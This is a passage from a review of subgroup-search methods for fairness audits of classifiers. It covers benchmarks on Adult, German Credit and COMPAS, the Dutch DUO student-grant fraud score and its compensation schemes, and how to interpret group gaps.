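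Xu and Vreeken chose the settings for every method by checking which ones best recovered the planted group, which an auditor of a real model can't do. DiffSub's accuracy fell when the exponent on group size was zero or well above 0.3. Every simulation also contains a planted group, so the results don't show what DiffSub returns when the difference between the populations is the same everywhere.

Bajaj and colleagues report no test with a planted group. They compare methods by running time and by the discrimination score of the group returned, but a group with a better score doesn't always match the true group better. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) gives an example from survival analysis, where the task was to find a region in which a survival model predicts well. The method that best recovered the planted region had a slightly worse prediction score than a version that skipped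 the step of expanding the region, though that version left out part of the planted region.

Size limits can also make the subgroup found differ from the planted one. Suppose a model refuses everyone in a group that makes up 20% of the population and accepts 70% of everyone else. With the limits of 45% and 55% from the case studies by Bajaj and colleagues, the search has to add at least another 25% of the population. If it finds the whole planted group and adds only this minimum, and the added people are typical of the rest, the discrimination score is 0.31 instead of 0.7, and the Jaccard similarity is 0.44. Simulations could measure how often this happens, and how much the result depends on the starting weights, the units of the attributes and the pruning of the tree.

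### Planted groups usually fit the search

In most of these studies, the planted group has the form that the new method looks for. Boxer and colleagues define theirs by lists of allowed values, the same form as Conditional Bias Scan's rules. Xu and Vreeken plant a set of intervals for a method that returns intervals, and most of the FairTree simulations have a planted difference along a single attribute. This is a reasonable way to check that a method works at all, but the method may be less accurate when the real group has a different form.

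The group in the earlier example consists of people with at least two of three characteristics: disabled, foreign-born and under 25. If all eight combinations are equally common, no search over conjunctions can find a closer match than a single characteristic, such as "disabled", which has a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 with the group.

The interaction Debelak planted was also relatively easy for a tree to find. The grader penalised boys who wrote about one of two topics. The scaled-sum version of FairTree found the problem in every dataset, and the shuffling version found it in 55% of them. The penalty lowers the average for all boys and for everyone who chose that topic, so either attribute alone reveals part of it. No single attribute reveals any of the pattern in the opening table, which FairTree misses.

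In their simulations, Boxer and colleagues shift everyone in the planted group by the same amount. They acknowledge that real bias may vary within a group for reasons unrelated to the attributes, and that it may affect groups that no list of attribute values describes neatly.

An auditor can reduce this problem by planting disadvantaged groups in the audit's own data. For example, they can change the model's predictions for a chosen set of people from favourable to unfavourable, run the search, and see whether it finds them. A permutation test already controls false alarms, but planting groups of different sizes and shapes, including the pattern in the opening table, shows which disparities the search would probably miss in that dataset.

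## Experiments on public datasets

Public datasets describe real people, whose attributes are correlated in ways that simulations rarely reproduce. But researchers haven't planted a disadvantaged group in these datasets, so they don't know in advance which group a model treats worst. They can still measure how long each search takes and how large a gap it finds.

### Three datasets and four rival methods

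Bajaj and colleagues tested their gradient search on the three most popular datasets in fairness research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field, counted 118 articles that used Adult, 81 that used COMPAS and 35 that used German Credit.

- **Adult** covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, with 100 attributes. The model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year, and "yes" is the favourable prediction.
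- **German Credit** covers 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank, with 20 attributes. The favourable prediction is a low credit risk.
- **COMPAS** covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with 10 attributes. The predictions come from the commercial tool itself, and the favourable one is a low risk of reoffending.

They compared the gradient search with four other methods:

- Enumeration checks every combination of values of up to k attributes, and tries every possible cut-off for continuous attributes.
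- Themis, a software-testing tool, runs the model on artificial people drawn evenly from all possible combinations of attributes.
- DDD finds common combinations of values, using the same kind of algorithm as DivExplorer, and measures the gap for each.
- FairDB looks for rules that link attribute values to predictions and hold for most records.

Themis, DDD and FairDB needed continuous attributes to be cut into three bands. Each run had a limit of 5,000 seconds. If a run reached the limit, Enumeration and Themis returned the best group found so far, but DDD and FairDB returned nothing. Bajaj and colleagues drew ten samples with replacement from each dataset, each the same size as the original. They ran every method on each sample for k = 2, 4, 6 and 8, and for three ranges of group size: 10–90%, 25–75% and 45–55% of the population.

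### The groups the search found

The case studies allowed up to five attributes and limited the group to between 45% and 55% of people. The result was then translated into a decision tree.

| Dataset | Disadvantaged group | Everyone else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Unmarried people | Married people | 0.40 |
| German Credit | People not recorded as male, and males who don't own a house or have a longer loan | Males who own a house and have a shorter loan | 0.22 |
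| COMPAS | People aged 25 or under, or with more than three prior offences | People over 25 with at most three prior offences | 0.45 |

On the Adult dataset, the model predicted a high income for 4% of unmarried people and 44% of married people. The search could use five attributes, but the pruned tree splits only on marital status. An auditor who checked one attribute at a time would have found the same gap, so this result doesn't show that the method can find a harmful combination of attributes.

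On German Credit, the model rated 67% of the people not recorded as male as low risk, compared with 87% of the males who owned a house and had a shorter loan. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the model discriminates against the first group based on sex, but the two groups also differ in housing and loan length. The disadvantaged group, which also includes some males, has a rate of about 65% (0.87 minus the score of 0.22), so the model must rate those males as low risk slightly less often than the non-males.

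The sex attribute is unreliable too. In the standard release of German Credit, one code covers both women who were married, separated or divorced and men who were single. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this data, although many fairness papers have tried.

The COMPAS result is better supported. Bajaj and colleagues note that it agrees with the analysis by ProPublica, the news organisation that released the data in 2016.

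All three scores come from the same records that the search used, so chance has probably inflated them a little. But the groups are too large for chance alone to explain the scores. For a group chosen in advance, the 95% margin of error would be less than 0.01 on Adult and about 0.05 on German Credit. Searching adds to that error, but not enough to account for the scores. If the German Credit model made its predictions at random, with the same overall rate of favourable ones, a least-squares rule over 20 unrelated, normally distributed attributes would typically score about 0.10, and one over 50 such attributes about 0.15.

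### Why the groups are so large

The size limits prevented the search from returning small intersections. In the opening example, young blue people are a quarter of the population, so a search with these limits would have rejected them. A conjunction can cover 45% of people only if every condition in it holds for at least 45% of people, which excludes nearly any rule about a minority.

In the trees for German Credit and COMPAS, the conjunction describes the favoured people, and the disadvantaged group is everyone else. The disadvantaged group in COMPAS includes both a 22-year-old with no record and a 50-year-old with ten prior offences. DivExplorer, with a much lower minimum group size, had found a narrower group in the same data, young men with more than three prior offences.

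The limits also capped the score. The two rates on Adult imply that the model predicted a high income for about 23% of people overall. A permitted group can contain at most 55% of the population, so at least 45% must be outside it. Even if everyone predicted to have a high income were outside the group, the rate there would be at most 0.23/0.45, so no permitted group could score above about 0.5.

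Bajaj and colleagues report that scores tended to fall as the minimum group size rose. The same data therefore contained smaller groups with larger gaps, but the case studies leave these groups out because they used the tightest limits of the three.

### Treating every attribute as sensitive

Bajaj and colleagues say that the choice of sensitive attributes should depend on the application and the organisation's ethics code, but their experiments used every attribute in the data, including loan duration, home ownership and prior offences. Treating prior offences as a sensitive attribute changes what a high score means, whether or not they can justify a gap.

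A model that uses its inputs will treat people with different inputs differently. If a bank approves only short loans, people who want long loans form a group with a score of 1. More generally, if the audited model is a logistic regression over the same attributes as the search, the people it refuses form a linear subgroup that also has a score of 1. Only the limits on group size and the number of attributes then stop the search from returning them.

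So a high score in these experiments mostly shows that the model's predictions depend on something in the data, which is true of any useful model. A score of 0.2 from a search limited to race, sex, age and disability would be more worrying than 0.4 from a search that could also use loan duration.

### Speed as the number of attributes grows

As expected, the running time of the gradient search barely changed between k = 2 and k = 8, while that of enumeration grew very quickly. Bajaj and colleagues count 94 categorical attributes in Adult. If each has two values, there are about 17,000 ways to fix the values of two attributes, 49 million ways to fix four and 28 trillion ways to fix eight. All four rival methods ran out of time on Adult at k = 4 and k = 8. Enumeration was faster than the gradient search only on COMPAS with k = 2.

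The advantage is real, but the way the data were coded probably exaggerates it. Kearns and colleagues list only 14 features for Adult, so the 94 categorical attributes are probably the individual values of eight original ones. With 14 attributes, at most about 164,000 conjunctions can each contain 10% or more of the population, the smallest minimum size used in these experiments. DivExplorer might therefore list all of these conjunctions in under a minute if the auditor cut the six continuous attributes into bands, but Bajaj and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison.

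The gradient search also had the highest score in most comparisons. Bajaj and colleagues say enumeration did worse because it often ran out of time and because it was choosing from a different set of groups. The second reason matters a lot when the group has to contain about half the population. Suppose people have ten independent yes-or-no attributes, each true for half of them. A conjunction of two values covers only a quarter of the population, so enumeration has 20 rules to choose from, one for each single value. A linear rule can select everyone with at least three of five chosen values, which is exactly half the population, and there are 8,064 rules of this kind alone.

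Even a poor optimiser could find a larger gap with so many more groups to search. Researchers have to compare a search with another over the same groups to find out how well it optimises.

### Checking GerryFair on a grid

Kearns and colleagues ran a small-scale experiment in their 2018 study of GerryFair, which uses regression to look for the worst linear subgroup. They trained a model to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, using only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents. At each round of training, they directly measured the size-weighted gap in false-positive rates for a grid of 400 linear rules.

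Before any correction, the largest gap was 0.028, and 61% of the rules had a gap above 0.02. The model wrongly predicted high violent crime more often for communities with many white and few black residents. By round 7, GerryFair had overcorrected and reversed the bias. The bias had returned to its original direction by round 13, but the swings became smaller, and by round 1,301 every rule on the grid had a gap below 0.0028. For a group whose members with negative labels make up 10% of the population, this is a fall from 28 percentage points to less than 3.

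Here, GerryFair's auditor didn't leave a large gap undetected. But the test was easy because it used only two attributes. The grid also contains at most 256 different groups, since every rule has a threshold of zero and doubling both weights doesn't change who passes it. Kearns and colleagues measured all their results on the training records because they wanted to study the algorithm's behaviour, not how well it generalised. On a balanced sample of 2,021 people from Adult, GerryFair hadn't converged after about 180,000 rounds.

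The same study gives some evidence that hidden combinations are a practical problem. Kearns and colleagues trained models to equalise false positive rates for each protected attribute separately, then used GerryFair's auditor to look for gaps in linear subgroups. On three of the four datasets, these models had much larger subgroup gaps than models trained with GerryFair. On the fourth, a dataset of law students, equalising the rates for each attribute also closed the gaps for most of the subgroups.

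### Integer programming against GerryFair

In a larger comparison, Němeček and colleagues (2026) used five prediction tasks from the 2018 census survey of Californians, with 4 to 12 protected attributes, and drew five random samples of 50,000 records for each task. They treated the true labels as predictions instead of training a model, so the gaps they measured are those of a model that is always right.

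With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the integer program consistently found linear subgroups with notably larger gaps than GerryFair. The solver didn't always find the best group in that time, so larger gaps may exist. With only five minutes, it found larger gaps than GerryFair on some of the datasets. In runs on all the records, the solver typically came within 2% of its final answer after a few minutes. It was slowest on ACS Employment, which has 378,817 records, and took about 1.3 hours to surpass GerryFair there.

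When the solver started from GerryFair's group, its result couldn't have been worse than GerryFair's. The improvement still matters because it measures how much GerryFair's auditor missed. A company that relied on GerryFair could declare a model fair at a tolerance that the model exceeds.

The search over conjunctions found the worst group on every task within ten minutes. The conjunctions were also easier to read than the linear rules. On the task about travel time to work, the conjunction with the largest gap was "female and white", while the linear rule had 18 weights.

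### Whether fairness limits hold on new records

Němeček and colleagues also trained models under a fairness limit. For each task they drew 20,000 records, trained on half and tested on the other half, which the search had not used either. They limited the false-positive gap to 0.01 on four tasks, and to 0.005 on the fifth because an ordinary model already met the looser limit there. The solver added a constraint for a subgroup only when a candidate model treated that subgroup too unequally, and it never needed more than 47 constraints, although some tasks had millions of subgroups.

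The models met the limit almost exactly on the training data. When the constraints covered conjunctions, the worst gap on the test data was slightly above the limit, in most cases by less than half the limit. If the limit is 0.01 and the test gap is 0.015, then for a group whose members with negative labels make up 10% of the population, the false positive rate differs from the overall rate by 15 percentage points instead of the permitted 10.

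Some of this excess is probably chance, because Němeček and colleagues searched the test data for its worst conjunction. With 10,000 records, the standard error of a single group's gap can be as high as 0.0025, so an excess of 0.005 would not be surprising for the worst of many groups.

When the constraints covered linear subgroups, the models usually met the limit for conjunctions on the test data too. GerryFair was less reliable. On ACS Public Coverage, its model was less accurate and exceeded the limit even on the training data.

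### How many records a search needs

Němeček and colleagues (2025) drew samples of increasing size, starting at 1,000 records, from ten census datasets. Five were the Californian tasks, and each of the other five compared the populations of two states, such as Hawaii and Maine. They compared the largest discrepancy in each sample with the largest in the full dataset. This is a useful test because the full dataset serves as a population whose worst group is known.

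The estimates needed far fewer records to approach their full-data value than did estimates of the total variation and Wasserstein distances, two standard measures of the difference between populations. The solver found the best conjunction within ten minutes in 237 of 250 runs. The other 13 were on three datasets with many attributes and many records. Two heuristic rule learners, Ripper and BRCG, found smaller discrepancies, and their answers sometimes differed between runs on the same data.

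However, some discrepancies in this test were so large that a sampling error of 0.05 hardly matters. The largest was about 0.7 between Hawaii and Maine and about 0.3 between Mississippi and New Hampshire. But if a model accepts half of all applicants, a size-weighted gap of 0.01 corresponds to a discrepancy of only 0.04, which is smaller than the sampling error. An auditor looking for gaps that small needs many more records than these results might suggest.

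### What the records represent

Benchmarks on public datasets can settle which search method is faster and which finds the larger gap in a given dataset, because anyone can time the search and recompute the gap in the group it returns. An exact solver can also show how far a heuristic's result falls short of the largest possible gap. These experiments don't establish that the gap exists among people outside the dataset. Whether it does depends partly on how people came to be included in the dataset.

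German Credit contains only people who received loans between 1973 and 1975, and its compilers deliberately oversampled bad credits. Its rates therefore don't describe the bank's applicants, then or now. Its documentation also reverses the coding of foreign workers, so a readable rule about foreign workers would refer to the wrong people. Adult is a sample of the US population from 1994, but its $50,000 threshold is arbitrary, and measures of fairness are very sensitive to it. No decision depends on predictions on Adult, so a favourable one doesn't benefit anyone.

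Of the three datasets, COMPAS comes closest to a real decision, but it covers one county, and its outcomes record new arrests rather than new offences. Differences in policing can therefore look like differences in reoffending. This affects searches that compare predictions with outcomes, such as Bias Scan, but not the score of 0.45, which uses only the tool's predictions. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* recommends scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on any of the three.

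Small datasets also provide little evidence about combinations of attributes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* divided half of German Credit into 32 intersectional groups averaging about 16 people each, and almost none of the gaps was statistically significant. On a dataset this small, an auditor can measure fairly well how a classifier treats half the population, but not how it treats the small groups that a subgroup search is meant to find.

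Bajaj and colleagues scored each group on the same sample they had searched to find it. The variation across the ten samples therefore shows how stable the best score is, but not whether any particular group's gap persists. They could have checked this on unused records with almost no extra work. Drawing 1,000 records with replacement leaves out about 37% of the originals, so each German Credit search left around 370 people unused. Applying the group's rule to those people would have given an estimate unaffected by chance patterns in the sample searched.

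## Audits of systems in use

Most of the models in those experiments never affected anyone, but researchers have run subgroup searches on two systems that did. One is a Dutch formula for deciding which students to investigate for grant fraud. The other is COMPAS, which US judges often consult when deciding whether to release someone before trial.

### How DUO scored students

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now about 2,300 euros a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. Some students claim the larger grant while still living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a risk score to help choose whose homes its inspectors would visit. It scored more than 350,000 students. A minister later told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the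 system followed fixed rules and used no artificial intelligence.

Holstege and colleagues give the formula in their audit:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment).

The education factor is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points are higher for younger students and for those who live closer to their parents. The adjustment adds up to 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending on their age when they registered away from home. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, and 80 or more as very high. Without the adjustment, the formula works like this:

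| Student | Points | Lowest vocational levels (× 1.2) | University (× 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–18, same postcode as parents | 120 | 144, very high | 96, very high |
| Aged 21–22, 2–5 km from parents | 65 | 78, high | 52, medium |
| Aged 25–50, 20–50 km from parents | 10 | 12, very low | 8, very low |

The formula does not use migration background. It does use the type of education, which changes the score but not the risk band for the youngest students living in their parents' postcode area. For a 21-year-old living a few kilometres away, the type of education determines whether DUO considers the student high risk.

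### What the clustering found

Journalists exposed the problem before any subgroup search did. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that the broadcaster NOS and the research platform Investico had interviewed 32 lawyers who had defended students accused of lying about where they lived. In 97% of the lawyers' 376 cases, the student came from an ethnic minority. Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on the use of algorithms, examined the score for DUO. In 2024 it obtained figures on students' migration background from Statistics Netherlands. Advalvas reported that these showed a slightly worse disparity than the earlier estimates, which relied partly on surnames.

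Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, then tested whether a search without any data on migration background would lead to the same students. They used bias-aware clustering, which repeatedly splits people into groups with similar attributes. Their main dataset covers students from 2014, the last year in which students at every level of education could receive the grant. They left out 34,050 students whose risk was unknown, for example because DUO didn't know how far away their parents lived, which left 214,599. The algorithm received each student's education type, age band, distance band and whether the score was high risk. It returned three clusters:

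| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, typically living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | More students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More vocational students, living closer to their parents |

A student has a non-European background here if they, or at least one of their parents, were born outside Europe.

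Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the records and tested them on the other 20%, where 49.5% of cluster 3 were high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else. If we treat a lower score as the favourable prediction, the discrimination score is 0.35 and the size-weighted gap is about 0.05.

A repeat of the analysis used data on 38,976 students from 2019, when the grant for living away was open mainly to vocational students. This time the algorithm returned two clusters, with high-risk rates of 46.3% and 17.3% in the held-out data, a difference of 29 percentage points. The published table gives the difference as 22.19, which is probably a copying error, because the 2014 table has the same figure for its first cluster. An estimated 36% of the students in the worse-treated cluster had a non-European background, against 14% in the other.

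### Why the clusters added little

The search was unusually easy because it clustered students by the same three attributes that DUO had used to score them. Those attributes have 160 possible combinations, and before the adjustment exactly half of them score 60 or more. Anyone with the published table can also find groups treated much worse than cluster 3. Every student who shares a postcode with their parents is classed as high risk, whatever their age or education. So is every vocational student who lives within two kilometres of their parents. The adjustment can't change this because it only adds points.

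An exhaustive search over conjunctions would therefore have found groups with a high-risk rate of 100%, provided they met its minimum size. The clustering found a rate of only 50% because it groups students by similarity rather than by their DUO scores. The significance tests also matter less than usual, because a fixed formula is already known to give different scores to students with different inputs.

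The result became informative only when Holstege and colleagues added outside statistics. They had no data on any individual's migration background, but Statistics Netherlands supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. Students with the same combination always fall into the same cluster, so a weighted average of these shares gives the cluster's share. The main errors come from rounding and from missing figures for combinations with fewer than ten students.

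Even so, cluster 3 is not the group that suffered discrimination. About 59% of its members had a Dutch or other European background, and most students with a non-European background were in the other two clusters. If background made no difference to the score within a cluster, the figures in the table would imply that about 28% of students with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 18% of other students. This 10-point gap is much smaller than the 35-point gap between cluster 3 and everyone else. The true gap may be larger or smaller, because scores probably do vary with background within each cluster.

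The statistics also show which parts of the formula caused the disadvantage. Vocational students and students living near their parents had a non-European background more often than other students, and the formula raised the scores of both groups. Age partly offset this, because the formula gave more points to younger students, while a non-European background was more common among students aged 23 or over.

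As Holstege and colleagues say, the audit is a validation of the clustering method. They already knew which disparity they hoped to find. An auditor who has the figures from Statistics Netherlands can compare them with the scores directly, without clustering, as the earlier audit did. Without those figures, an auditor would learn from the clusters that DUO often flags vocational students who live near their parents, which DUO already knew because it had written the formula. The finding could still have prompted someone to ask who those students were, and Holstege and colleagues recommend the tool only as a starting point for human experts.

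The search also covered only the first stage of the process. Staff then used the risk category to decide whom to investigate, inspectors visited homes, and DUO judged the evidence. Cursor reports that the discrimination grew at every stage. The score alone couldn't produce a figure close to the 97% in the lawyers' cases, although students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of everyone DUO accused. The audit couldn't compare error rates either, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the nearly 300,000 students in the two datasets.

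### Apology and compensation

In March 2024 the education minister concluded that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice had disadvantaged a protected group, and he apologised on behalf of the government. He based his conclusion on an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC, according to the education ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024).

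That November the government decided to return all fines and reclaimed grants resulting from the risk-based checks. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* put the cost at 61 million euros. Several dozen students received the first 200,000 euros in early 2025, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025).

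A second scheme covers damages. In Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a new minister accepted that the state was liable because DUO's decisions had broken the ban on discrimination and data protection law, and the home visits had violated students' privacy. The offer depends on what happened after the visit:

- About 10,000 students whom DUO fined or ordered to repay their grant can accept 2,000 euros plus interest, or ask for an individual assessment.
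- About 12,000 students whom inspectors visited without further consequences can receive 500 euros.
- Up to 4,000 students visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 can apply for the same amounts, but DUO has no reliable list of them.

The ministry expects this scheme to cost 80 million euros, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who really were living with their parents and whose scores were therefore right. The minister accepts this because DUO obtained its evidence unlawfully in every case.

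Since June 2023, DUO has chosen students for checks at random. It is also preparing a new risk model. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) names a shortage of clean, reliable data from past checks as an obstacle to validating that model. The random checks should help. Under the old system, inspectors mostly visited students with high risk scores, so the records of those visits can't show how common fraud was among other students.

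In its final report of June 2026, a state commission on discrimination and racism recommended that the government end data-driven profiling of citizens (Advalvas, *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’*, 2026). The commission would prefer agencies to check a random sample or everyone.

### COMPAS and Conditional Bias Scan

Boxer and colleagues ran Conditional Bias Scan, which compares parts of a protected class with similar people outside it, on the COMPAS data from Broward County. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Three of the groups they found are:

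| Group found | Comparison | Measure | Group | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | Other men | Labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend | 44% | 19% |
| Under 25, arrested for a felony | 25 or over, arrested for a felony | Labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend | 55% | 29% |
| Men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences | Men under 25 with at most five prior offences | Reoffended among those labelled high risk | 52% | 67% |

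All three results were significant at the 5% level in a permutation test, but the test doesn't correct for the number of protected classes. The full results cover at least 14 classes with four scans each, and 56 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average. This matters little for the three groups in the table, which have some of the highest scores in the study, but it is a reason to distrust the weaker results.

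ProPublica had already reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labels Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. The scan shows that the disparity is concentrated among men. Boxer and colleagues' figures imply rates of roughly 35% for Black women and 23% for other women, a gap of about 12 points, compared with 25 points for men. The published rates are rounded, so the estimate for women could be wrong by several points in either direction. The difference is less visible when men are compared with all defendants, because the overall gap is 22 points (42% for Black defendants and 20% for others).

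The scans that compare people with the same score or the same label found no significant bias against Black defendants. Both results can be true when reoffending rates differ between groups, as in the simulations.

Two measures give opposite results for age, so an auditor who had used only one would have named only one age group. Among people who did not reoffend, the young were much more likely to have a high-risk label, which suggests that COMPAS is too harsh on the young. But among men with few prior offences who were labelled high risk, the older ones reoffended less often than the younger ones, which suggests that it is too harsh on the old. The results differ partly because, again, the young reoffend more, 56% of them against 46% of older defendants.

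At least one result in the full list looks unreliable. Among women with six or more prior offences who did not reoffend, 80% had a high-risk label, compared with 65% of similar men. There were only 40 such women, yet the scan gave them a score of 46.9. The score would have been about 2 if each woman's expected rate had been 65%. The model that supplies the expected rates must therefore have produced rates far from 65% for many of these women. The result for Black men doesn't raise the same concern, because their score of 100.9 fits an expected rate of about 25%, which is fairly close to the 19% for other men.

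### Black defendants with little criminal history

Black defendants in Broward County had more prior offences on average than other defendants, so a difference in their scores might only reflect their records. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2019), in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers*, built a search that tries to remove this explanation. It looks for a group in which people have similar attributes but the chance of a high-risk label still depends strongly on race. Their auditor works in three steps:

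1. Reweight the defendants so that Black defendants and others have the same mix of ages, charges and prior offences.
2. Train a classifier to predict, from those attributes, where race and label coincide, which means that a defendant is either Black and high risk or neither.
3. Give more weight to people for whom race and label don't coincide, and train again. Each round narrows the group towards the people with the largest disparity, until it reaches a minimum size.

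They repeated this on 100 random divisions of about 7,000 defendants, searching 70% of the records each time and measuring the result on the other 30%. Their threshold for high risk was a score of 8 or more, stricter than the one Boxer and colleagues used. The averages were:

| | All Black defendants | All others | Black defendants in the group found | Others in the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
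| Prior felonies | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| High risk | 14% | 5% | 6% | 2% |

The group consists of people with little criminal history. Black defendants had nearly the same number of prior felonies as the others in the group, but were about three times as likely to be labelled high-risk. When Gitiaux and Rangwala searched for differences by sex instead of race, they found none.

Whether this group is treated worse than Black defendants in general depends on the measure. The ratio is slightly higher than the 2.7 for all defendants, but the gap falls from 9 percentage points to 4. A search for the largest discrimination score would have ranked the whole population above this group. The ratio is imprecise because it divides one small number by another. The 6% rate had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across the 100 splits.

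The result is good evidence that differences in criminal history don't explain the whole disparity, but it doesn't show that COMPAS responds to race itself. Gitiaux and Rangwala matched defendants on at most five attributes, while COMPAS may use up to 137 variables from a questionnaire, according to research that Boxer and colleagues cite. Two people with the same record and age could differ on many of those variables. The published version of the study, *mdfa* (2019), accordingly describes its measure as associational, not causal.

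### Has a search found a group nobody suspected?

Neither case is a clear example of a subgroup search finding a previously unknown disparity, because journalists had exposed both disparities before anyone ran a search. The searches then described the affected people in more detail. Boxer and colleagues call some of the biases they found in COMPAS "previously undocumented". The best candidate is men aged 25 or over with at most five prior offences, since most criticism of COMPAS on age concerned its treatment of the young. But Boxer and colleagues used the same records to find this group and to measure its rates, so the gap may be smaller among other defendants, and nobody has yet confirmed it in another county.

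Audit findings may also stay private. Holstege and colleagues point out that auditors often have restricted access to data and that the law doesn't always require them to publish their reports. A bank that discovered its lending model treated a subgroup badly could correct the model without telling anyone.

DUO's next risk model could provide a better test. The minister has promised an independent check before DUO starts using it. If the auditors search for disadvantaged subgroups during that check, write down the rules that define each one, and compare the results with figures on migration background, they could find a disparity before an inspector visits anyone.

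## Whether the group found has been discriminated against

Suppose an auditor finds that DUO's next model flags one group of students far more often than the rest, and the gap recurs the following year. DUO might still have a good reason for the gap. A search only measures how differently the model treats people, so the auditor needs other evidence to decide whether the difference is discrimination.

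### Which attributes to search

Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that distinguishing between part-time and full-time staff in occupational pensions was indirect discrimination, because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women.

Suppose a company has 500 women and 500 men, and 160 of the women and 40 of the men work part-time. A model refuses a pension to exactly those 200 people. A search over sex alone finds that the model refuses 32% of women and 8% of men, a discrimination score of 0.24. A search over every attribute returns the part-time workers, with a score of 1.

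The second result is just the model's decision rule, which the company already knew. This is the usual drawback of searching everything the model uses. But the rule identifies the practice a court would examine, and the search can find it even if nobody recorded the workers' sex. The auditor can then ask who the part-time workers are.

Němeček and colleagues search only protected attributes. The best argument for this choice is that a large gap then needs an explanation, because being a woman under 25 is not in itself a reason to refuse someone a loan, whereas a history of missed payments may be. There are also fewer rules to search, so an alarming group is less likely to appear by chance. The search can also detect the effect of a proxy (an attribute that stands in for a protected one), as it does for the women in the pension example, although it doesn't identify the proxy. The search fails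 when the data don't include the protected attribute, and European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation.

A search limited to legally protected attributes also misses groups that the law doesn't name. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, points out that protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively new, so such a search would once have left them out. But she also shows why adding attributes isn't enough to establish whether a group has been discriminated against. In her example, a hiring algorithm learns from past employees to prefer Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees to Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees. A search over all attributes could return the second group, but it couldn't determine whether their poor record at the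 company was a coincidence.

A search can't find a group if the data lack the relevant category, whichever columns it uses. Kong describes airport body scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female". A nonbinary traveller may set off the alarm either way, but a search over the scanner's records can't return nonbinary people as a group.

The Conditional Bias Scan of Boxer and colleagues is a reasonable compromise, because its result always concerns a protected class but can also show the situations, such as felony arrests, in which the disadvantage occurs. If the data include the protected attributes, an auditor could start with this scan and then search over all attributes for the rule responsible.

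### Comparing people who are alike

A raw gap compares everyone in the group with everyone else. A conditional gap compares only people who are alike in the respects that should matter to the decision. The two can differ completely. Suppose a lender's model approves 30% of applicants with low incomes and 80% of those with high incomes, whatever group they belong to:

| | Low income | High income | Approved overall |
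|---|---|---|---|
| Group found | 80 people | 20 people | 40% |
| Everyone else | 20 people | 80 people | 70% |

The raw gap is 30 percentage points, but among people with similar incomes there is no gap at all.

Comparing error rates takes the true outcomes into account but does not avoid this problem. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model, tested on unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently for different groups.

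In the same example, suppose half of the low-income applicants would default and only 10% of the high-income ones would, again whatever their group. A model that uses only income can be right about at most 50% of low-income applicants and 90% of high-income ones, so its accuracy is at most 58% for the group found and 82% for everyone else. A lender using only income could close this gap only by predicting worse for everyone else, which would help nobody. Differences in base rates (how often the outcome occurs in each group) affect false positive rates in a similar way, as the simulations with COMPAS data showed.

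A model can have a high error rate for a group because the group's outcomes are unusually hard to predict, even if it does as well for them as any model could. This is a bigger problem for a search than for a check of groups named in advance, because a search for the largest error gap will tend to pick out such groups.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled comparison. The auditor weights the population so that it has the same mix of incomes as the group, and then compares the classifier's accuracy on the group with its accuracy on the weighted population. In the example, low-income applicants are half of the population and 80% of the group. After weighting, accuracy on the population is also 58%, so income explains the whole gap.

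What the auditor should control for depends on how the groups differ:

- If people with the same attributes face the same risk in every group, controlling for the attributes explains the gap, provided the model doesn't use group membership or is the best possible one.
- If base rates differ but people with the same outcome have similar attributes in every group, controlling for the outcome explains it, provided the model doesn't use group membership.
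- In the other cases that Pfohl and colleagues study, neither is enough. Controlling for the risk score works if the model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible for every group.

One test of the method used US census data to compare racial and ethnic groups. When the model predicted income, the recorded attributes explained much of the difference in performance between groups. When it predicted enrolment in public health insurance, the attributes generally didn't explain much of the difference, and adding race or ethnicity to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group. So people with similar records but different races or ethnicities had different chances of being enrolled, and a model without that information misjudged those chances for most groups.

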